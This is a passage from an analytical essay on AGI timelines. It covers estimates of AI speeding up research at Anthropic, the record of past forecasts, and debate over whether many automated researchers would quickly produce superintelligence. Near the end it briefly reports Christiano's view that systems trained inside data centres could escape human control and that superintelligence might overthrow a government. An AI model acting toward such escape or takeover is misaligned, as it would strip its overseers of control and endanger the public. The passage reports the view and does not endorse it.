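The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That fits if the twofold speedup is the product of two factors, in which case AI would contribute 2^0.8, or 1.74, and other causes 2^0.2, or 1.15.

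In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. It was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group quickly tried several ways of turning it and related evidence into a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
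| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date but is probably the least reliable. It discards nearly all of the simulations and keeps a few with extreme settings. In most of those, AI already had about as much research taste as a typical researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the simulations must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. When something happens that was very unlikely according to a model, either the model or the report of what happened may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model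 and reached no firm conclusion.

The straight-line method deserves more attention because it doesn't assume any further acceleration. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, it will match the best human researcher's before the end of 2027. That date depends on measuring the recent pace correctly and on a guess about how far AI's taste is from that level.

### Does AI explain the acceleration?

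Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

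Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI accounted for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution would be a factor of only 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues make their inference conditional on METR being right, and not all of their other methods use METR's figure. This only partly answers the objection, because several of those methods rely on what Anthropic or its employees report about themselves. If employees misjudge their own speed, the error would affect more than one row of the table.

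A speed-up of this size would also require AI to help researchers enormously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If training compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better software takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
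3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speed-up, which fits Cotra's estimate well. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such answers hard to believe. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the best AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress being 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

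That figure is probably too low for Anthropic, because it comes from another company and the question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be slightly higher. Still, the question is better than asking people how many times faster they work, because it makes them consider what they would give up.

Tadepalli argues that part of the acceleration could also come from faster growth in compute for experiments. METR largely ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic's experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI.

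Even if METR is right about Anthropic, its study covers only AI research. People who expect AGI much later often argue that AI will run short of good data or reliable feedback in other fields. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence has no bearing on that argument. The evidence therefore supports the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher much better than it supports the forecast of a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

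### A simpler model with a later date

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It gives a median of 2032 for the automation of 99% of the work in AI research and development. Kwa starts from the fraction of the work that AI can do, *f*, and assumes that people have to do the rest. If AI's share takes almost no time, research labor speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f*). Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast.

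Kwa put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. It rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The steepness of the curve is a guess. At one end of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 times as much effective compute, and at the other end it takes 67 times as much.

The later date comes largely from deliberately cautious assumptions. In Kwa's model, AI never automates all of the work, progress doesn't speed up from growing skill at choosing experiments, and time horizons don't grow faster and faster. One assumption is less cautious than in the AI Futures model, because extra compute can more easily make up for a shortage of labor. Kwa wrote the model in about 15 hours, nine months before METR published its study of Anthropic, and puts little weight on the exact date.

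The two models' forecasts differ less than their dates suggest. Most of Kwa's simulations still have AI companies producing 300 to 3,000 times as much research in 2035 as in early 2026. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. Kwa's model gives a date after 2036 only if both automation increases slowly as AI improves and software improvements become much harder to find.

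## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting AGI since the first computers, and their record is one way to judge today's forecasts. The most famous early predictions gave dates that were much too soon. Over the last two years, however, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". He was predicting roughly full automation of labor by 1985. More than forty years after that date, no machine is close to being able to do all the work a person can.

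In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". He meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Nobody built one by the end of the century. But someone who gives events a 55% chance should expect to be wrong 45% of the time, so the failed forecast counts less against Good than Simon's does against him.

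Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

These three forecasts are famous partly because they were bold. Hardly anyone quotes the more cautious answers from the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed dozens of computer scientists. Most of them thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

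### Is AGI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, experts always predict AGI in about twenty years, which is close enough to attract funding but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and counted how many years ahead it was. Of the 62 predictions labeled as expert, 21 (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead. That is more than in any other period of similar length, but two thirds of the predictions fell outside it, so the joke is only partly true.

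A forecast can also be reasonable even if its date keeps moving back. Suppose AGI needs a discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year. The median forecast is then 20 years away, and it stays 20 years away until the discovery is made.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AGI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between forecasters' ages and how long they expected AI to take, so older forecasters did not expect it noticeably sooner.

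The paper's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. This was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Several people, including Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

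| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on very small numbers, but the groups seem to differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. The whole collection probably leans toward early dates too, because, as MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) points out, people who thought AI was close were more likely to say so in public.

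The paper's other argument doesn't depend on the faulty column. Experts get good at judging things when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Nobody who predicts AGI for 2045 gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are much better at estimating how long hard work will take than how long a new insight will take, and they give the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. The next set of forecasts shows that they were right about that too.

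### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

In October 2026 Todd scored a year and a half of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath, in the first row, is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competition programming problems.

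| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
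| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

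The misses are related, because one surprise, that the faster trend continued, would put mathematics, programming and revenue all ahead of forecast. Six errors in the same direction are therefore much weaker evidence of a general bias than six independent errors would be.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. In 2025 the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast wasn't wrong, but few of those experts can have expected it to come true within about a year. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict rapid success in mathematics, but Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

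Forecasts made a few months earlier did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 421 forecasters' answers with the results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, they expected 88% and the result was 80.9%. On a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Their largest error was underestimating the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, at $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Most of the forecasters already expected AGI soon, so they were much more optimistic than the average expert.

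### Forecasters who graded themselves

*AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than nearly all of these forecasts. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they revised this to about 75%. At 75%, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes 16 months in reality.

The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. The average also depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over categories gave 65%, while a plain average over all the individual predictions gave 75% even in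 February.

If events after April 2025 unfolded at 65% of the scenario's speed, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. But the pace may not stay constant for long. In February, AI's contribution to AI research was among the things behind schedule, and by November the group estimated that it was five months ahead.

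*AI 2027* was a quarter or a third too fast overall, but Todd still considers it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its error was small compared with those in the table.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from AI models. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable simple video game, and was close to making a coherent four-minute film. It was unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party.

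Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and several people doubted that an AI could explain its results well enough. AI was far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December. By mid-August about four were done, depending on how generously one judges. That is a good result for a forecaster, if a little slow. Her 2025 predictions were mostly too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue.

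### What company leaders got wrong

In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). No such AI existed by then, and Musk had moved the deadline to 2026 at the latest, "for sure", according to *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata's yearly collection of forecasts on the forum LessWrong. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, thought AI could probably do any job on a screen better, faster and cheaper by 2026. In November 2026 the best model still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

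Dario Amodei's best-known missed forecast was much closer. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disagreed, estimating that AI wrote about half of the code the company adopted, though some teams had reached 90%. In January 2026 an Anthropic engineer said on X that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). The prediction was much further off for programmers in general, but if the engineer is right, it came true at Anthropic at most about four months late.

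This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take six to 18 months. Musk's forecast fails even with that extra time. The dates set for the biggest predictions are only now arriving. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Amodei has also said that by 2026 or 2027 AI will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

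### How forecasts can be both too early and too late

Jessicata found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, while Todd found that almost everyone underestimated it. Much of the difference comes from whose predictions they looked at. Jessicata acknowledges that people who make striking public predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI. The panelists Todd looked at had to answer the same questions whatever they expected.

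The two also looked at different kinds of achievement. AI has beaten benchmarks more easily than forecasters expected, but this has led to less practical ability than people hoped. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That took until 1997, and the winning machine could only play chess. Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2025. Developers had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would get better at everything, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how they still couldn't reliably book a flight. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

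Revenue doesn't fit this pattern very well. Customers paid nearly twice what even the optimists expected, so they evidently find AI useful, not just impressive, for some work, above all programming, long before it can take over a whole job.

Another reason AGI forecasts look too early is that, as long as AGI doesn't exist, a forecast can only be proved wrong once its date has passed. A forecast of 2060 can't be proved wrong yet, even if AGI arrives in 2028. Every confident forecast whose date has passed was wrong, but that doesn't show that the remaining ones are too early. Most forecasts, including nearly all of those made since 2022, are for dates that are still in the future.

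### How far to trust a date

The record is a good reason to make forecasts less certain. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that are right half the time have to be about 2.4 times as wide to be right 90% of the time, so a ten-year range for AGI would become a 24-year one. Most of the extra years would have to come at the late end, since AGI can't arrive in the past, but the chance that it comes very soon should also go up a little.

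Earlier forecasts have missed in both directions, so they don't support correcting every date the same way. Simon allowed 20 years for something that has already taken 61, and the same proportional error would stretch a ten-year forecast to more than 30 years. Progress at 75% of the speed predicted in *AI 2027* would stretch it to about 13. The AI researchers who made forecasts in December 2024 expected to wait 29 years for a mathematical result that took less than two, and an error of that size would shorten ten years to about seven months. Cotra saw the same problem on a smaller scale and didn't automatically raise her chances of the most extreme outcomes when easier milestones came early.

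So far, short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to believe. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 predicted what would happen in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

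## The argument that many AI programmers would quickly build superhuman general intelligence

Most forecasts of superintelligence within the next few years rely on a shortcut. AI wouldn't have to learn each kind of cognitive work separately. It would only have to become good at programming and AI research, and a huge number of copies would then work out how to build AI that can do everything else. The argument has five premises:

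1. AI will write programs and do AI research as well as skilled people.
2. Companies can run a great many copies of it at once, and run them faster than people work.
3. The copies' work adds up, so a million of them achieve far more than a few hundred researchers.
4. Their work makes AI better.
5. The improvement extends to all cognitive tasks, not just programming and research.
6. So, soon after AI matches skilled programmers and researchers, it will be much better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

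We can safely assume that AI programmers would improve AI at first, because human researchers have done so in the same way for decades. Later, they could run short of good ideas or of chips for experiments.

### From one brilliant machine to a hundred million researchers

I. J. Good gave the best-known early version of this argument in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that was better than anyone at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The conclusion follows easily because Good starts with a machine that already surpasses people at all intellectual work, but he doesn't explain how anyone would build it.

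In 2010, Chalmers started with a less capable AI, about as intelligent as an average person. He argued that people could improve it until it was more intelligent than anyone if they had built it by an "extendible" method, one that gives better results as people refine it. Machine learning has been extendible so far. Having children isn't, since parents can't refine the method to get a child ten times as clever, and copying a brain may not be either. An AI more intelligent than any person would be better than people at designing AI, so it could design a better successor, which could do the same. Each gain in intelligence has to bring a proportionate gain in skill at designing AI, or the improvements may get smaller and smaller. Chalmers allowed decades for each stage.

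In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based the argument on many automated researchers instead of one brilliant machine. He expected a leading company to go from a few hundred researchers to the equivalent of 100 million, who would fit ten years of progress in AI methods into one year or less. AI researchers read papers, think of questions, test ideas in experiments and interpret the results, all at a computer, so AI could take over their job while it was still bad at robotics or biology.

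This starting point is much easier to reach than Good's or Chalmers's, but the argument needs two assumptions that theirs did not. It assumes that many copies of an AI programmer can achieve what one brilliant machine would, and that AI that is good at programming can produce AI that is good at every job.

### How many copies could a company run?

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so a company that can train one can run many copies at once. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the chips used to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second.

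In October 2025, Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, worked out a figure for GPT-5:

1. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models. In practice, they could do about 10^25 operations a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each fragment of text, so the chips could produce somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion fragments a day. After also looking at how much people used ChatGPT, Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.
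3. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million fragments to do what takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of human work is therefore worth 0.8 to 8 million.
4. Dividing 19 trillion by those figures gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Another method, which counts each fragment of text from GPT-5 as equal to a fragment of human thought, gives 80 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Even 400,000 is 40 times the number of people employed by the leading AI companies, which had only about 10,000 employees in total, not all of them researchers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI had about 50% more computing power by the end of 2025, which would raise the combined estimate to about 11 million.

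The estimated number of AI researchers depends heavily on how much text counts as an hour's work. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks 100 fragments of text a minute, or 6,000 an hour. He expected the chips available in 2027 to produce about a trillion fragments an hour, enough for almost 200 million researchers. He set half the chips aside for experiments, which left about 100 million researchers. If an hour of work takes 100,000 to 1 million fragments, the remaining chips would equal between half a million and 5 million researchers.

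Even these numbers may be too high for AI programmers, because they have to work with long texts. For each new fragment, the chips have to fetch stored data about everything in the model's context window, so long texts slow them down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the effect for Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model from 2026. If all the Blackwell systems that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 ran this model, they could write about 20 billion fragments a second in reply to requests 8,000 fragments long, but only 500 million in reply to requests 128,000 fragments long. At 35 fragments a second for each copy, that is about 570 million copies with the shorter requests and 14 million with the longer ones.

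These copies could do only the tasks the model can already do. The first AI to match human researchers might also need to think for a very long time. Forethought gives the example of AI that needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so that 10 million copies would equal only a few thousand experts. The thinking time needed would then fall as methods improved. A company that moved all of these chips to research would also lose its income from customers.

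In practice, companies are nowhere near the hundreds of AI workers per employee that the chips might allow. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 workdays from agents for every human workday. The ratio is probably higher now, since Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found rapid growth in the value of the agents' work at list prices, but it is likely still far below the hundreds. One likely reason is that people have to find work for the agents and check what they produce.

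### Does the work of a million copies add up?

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The delay described by Brooks's law has two main causes. Newcomers need training from people who would otherwise be working, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. A team of 10 has 45 pairs who might need to talk (10 × 9 / 2), a team of 100 has 4,950, and a million copies of an AI programmer would have about 500 billion.

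Aschenbrenner replies that a company could train one AI researcher and then copy it, and that the copies could share what is in their context windows. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts blog post from the time of GPT-4, adds that a team of AIs would never have to wait for its only expert, because the company could copy the expert's memories.

Duplicating an AI programmer avoids nearly all the work of training another one, but the copies would still have to work at communicating, even if they shared context. At 35 fragments a second, a copy writes 126,000 fragments an hour. Eight copies write about a million an hour, as much as some leading models' context windows could hold in spring 2026. In a group of a thousand, no copy could read everything the others wrote. The copies would have to write summaries and decide who needs to know what, as people do.

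Running fewer, faster copies would help. Aschenbrenner cites a rule by which a company can replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. By this rule, 100 million copies at five times human speed could become about a million at roughly 100 times. The total amount of work would fall to about a fifth, but each copy would have far fewer colleagues to keep up with, and a project that takes a person a year would take less than four days if it didn't have to wait for experiments.

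Duplicated effort may be a worse problem for copies than for people. If 1,000 researchers each pick at random from 1,000 promising ideas, they will try only 632 of them on average, because some will pick the same one. A manager can prevent this by assigning each researcher a different idea. But copies of one model tend to think alike, and if 1,000 copies can come up with only 50 different ideas, assigning those ideas won't give the other 950 copies anything useful to do.

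Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and they often allow for it by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. If the power were 0.5, to pick a number for illustration, a million times as many researchers would do only a thousand times as much useful research, which is still an enormous increase. Forethought's graph of how fast AI might improve leaves out this effect.

Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised an objection that Aschenbrenner calls perhaps the most compelling he has heard. At least tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet most of the progress in leading models seems to come from perhaps a thousand people inside companies. If extra researchers helped so much, academics should contribute far more. Bradbury thinks they don't because they lack enough chips for experiments. Aschenbrenner answers that only a few thousand of them are comparable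 to the companies' researchers, that most worked on something other than language models until recently, and that they don't know what the companies have learned. AI copies inside a company would know all of that. His reply is reasonable, but it implies that a researcher's value depends heavily on working on the right problem, and adding copies isn't enough to identify that problem.

### When AI does only nine tenths of the work

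Even if the copies' work adds up perfectly, it speeds up only the parts of research that they can do. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967 for computers that divide a program among several processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it a hundred times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is only about nine times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 10 days, a tenfold speedup.

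| Share of the work AI can do | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

The top row uses a real figure. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If people did everything else at their old speed, research and development overall would be at most about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, or lower, because people may still take part in the work it does.

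AI may also learn to do the remaining 10%, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Aschenbrenner accepts that the last 10% of a researcher's job may be especially hard to automate, but guesses that this will cause a delay of only a couple of years. He expected AI to make the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027, and more than 3 times as fast a year later, when AI could do over 90% of it. By 2028 or 2029, he expected the work to be at least 10 times as fast. The forecast for 2026 looks about right if the AI Futures Project's disputed estimate that AI makes this work 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic is correct.

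The table also shows that most of the speed-up comes very late. If AI is a hundred times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from half to 90% brings research to about nine times its speed without AI, and raising the share to 99% brings it to 50 times. Modest effects today are therefore weak evidence against a large jump later.

Some of the remaining work doesn't depend on ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says people there still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. AI might become good at choosing priorities, but a company or a government could insist that people make the decision to deploy however good AI becomes. If human checks always took 10 days of the 100-day project, research could be at most ten times as fast.

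### From AI research to everything else

Automated research might produce AI that is much better at research and programming but not at much else. Mowshowitz gives the usual view, that a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would use it to build better AI and quickly reach a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of the argument but not this conclusion. Lambert, who works on language models, expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs, and thinks it could automate research on pretraining in two or three years, at least the choice of data and network designs. Experiments would then be far easier, but the models would not be "dramatically different in nature".

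Patel's essay of November 13, 2026 argues for the usual view by comparing AI research with mathematics. AI has become extremely good at well-defined mathematical problems, though Patel accepts Ord's doubts about whether it can ask deep questions. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where people mainly want to understand things. AI companies mainly want methods that work, even if no one understands why, so a machine that keeps trying well-defined ideas is more useful to them than to mathematicians.

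Patel adds that AI research has many easy discoveries left for anyone who can connect existing ideas, and that AI does this very well. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from a 2017 paper, but researchers had already recognized the advantages of its main ingredient, attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

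This is a good reason to expect AI to do well at much of AI research, but the argument also depends on that research improving everything else. Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that it will, because better ways of learning are useful almost everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for other text and for images. They first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple programs, and the same models are now useful in many other fields. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 still can't do the job of Patel's video editor, but it does almost everything far better than GPT-3.

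One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is finding a measure worth improving. Patel suggests several, including a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on pre-1700 material could work out general relativity. Loss is the easiest to measure. The video game is a better test because it measures learning itself, but none of these measures would show whether a model could run a department.

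The strongest case against this step comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have nothing for their models to practice on. Programming is an exception because the text is the work, and the internet is full of finished programs. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game, and writes that "there is no Github for closing a Series B". (GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of fundraising from investors.)

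Reed thinks simulated practice wouldn't solve this. Copies in a data center can't tell whether they are getting better at a job without doing it for real. They also can't simulate a market accurately, because it depends on the preferences of millions of people, which become known only when those people choose. So Reed thinks AI will get good at most other jobs only as companies use it for them, which will be slow and expensive.

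Patel and Reed both think that better data has contributed more to recent progress than better algorithms, but they draw opposite conclusions. Reed expects progress to stall wherever data is missing. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better artificial text. AI researchers did that work without being experts in any other field, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too. But the study covers pretraining on text, and filtering can't supply information that nobody wrote down.

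People start new jobs without millions of examples and learn as they go, so automated researchers might invent a method that lets AI do the same. Reed answers that these researchers couldn't tell which method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, since unfamiliar games, programs and scientific puzzles provide a good deal of variety. Models have also improved recently at work that people have to judge, such as Epoch AI's office tasks, though we can't tell from the scores whether the improvement came from better general learning or from practice on similar tasks.

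AI might also become dangerous without being good at everything. Christiano thinks people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling some systems trained entirely inside a data center (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development. Such a system might be dangerous even if Reed is right that it would be a poor manager.

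If AI does need real practice, the number of copies matters again. Epoch AI points out that millions of copies could share what they learn at work, so they could pick up missing skills very quickly. Their speed would depend on how soon they find out whether they did well. A conversation can show within minutes whether someone has been persuaded, so AI could get a great deal of practice at persuasion in a week. Management would take much longer to learn. Ten thousand copies in ten thousand companies could gain ten thousand years of experience in one year, if the companies let them, but they would still have to wait that year to see how a one-year plan turned out. Learning to judge which lines of research will matter in ten years would take even longer.

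## Whether AI research would speed itself up or run into limits

Suppose a company has AI that can do all the work of its researchers, and a fixed number of chips to run it on. Each improvement in the software lets the AI do more research on the same chips, which helps it find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Progress speeds up only if the AI's capacity for research grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

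Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress fizzles out. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up even though the doubling took more papers than the first.

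### When doublings get shorter

The same idea as an equation is

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *b*) × *L*^*a*,

where *S* is software efficiency and *L* is research labor. This is nearly the AI Futures model's equation, with *b* instead of *β* for how quickly improvements get harder to find. The new exponent, *a*, reflects how well extra labor adds up.

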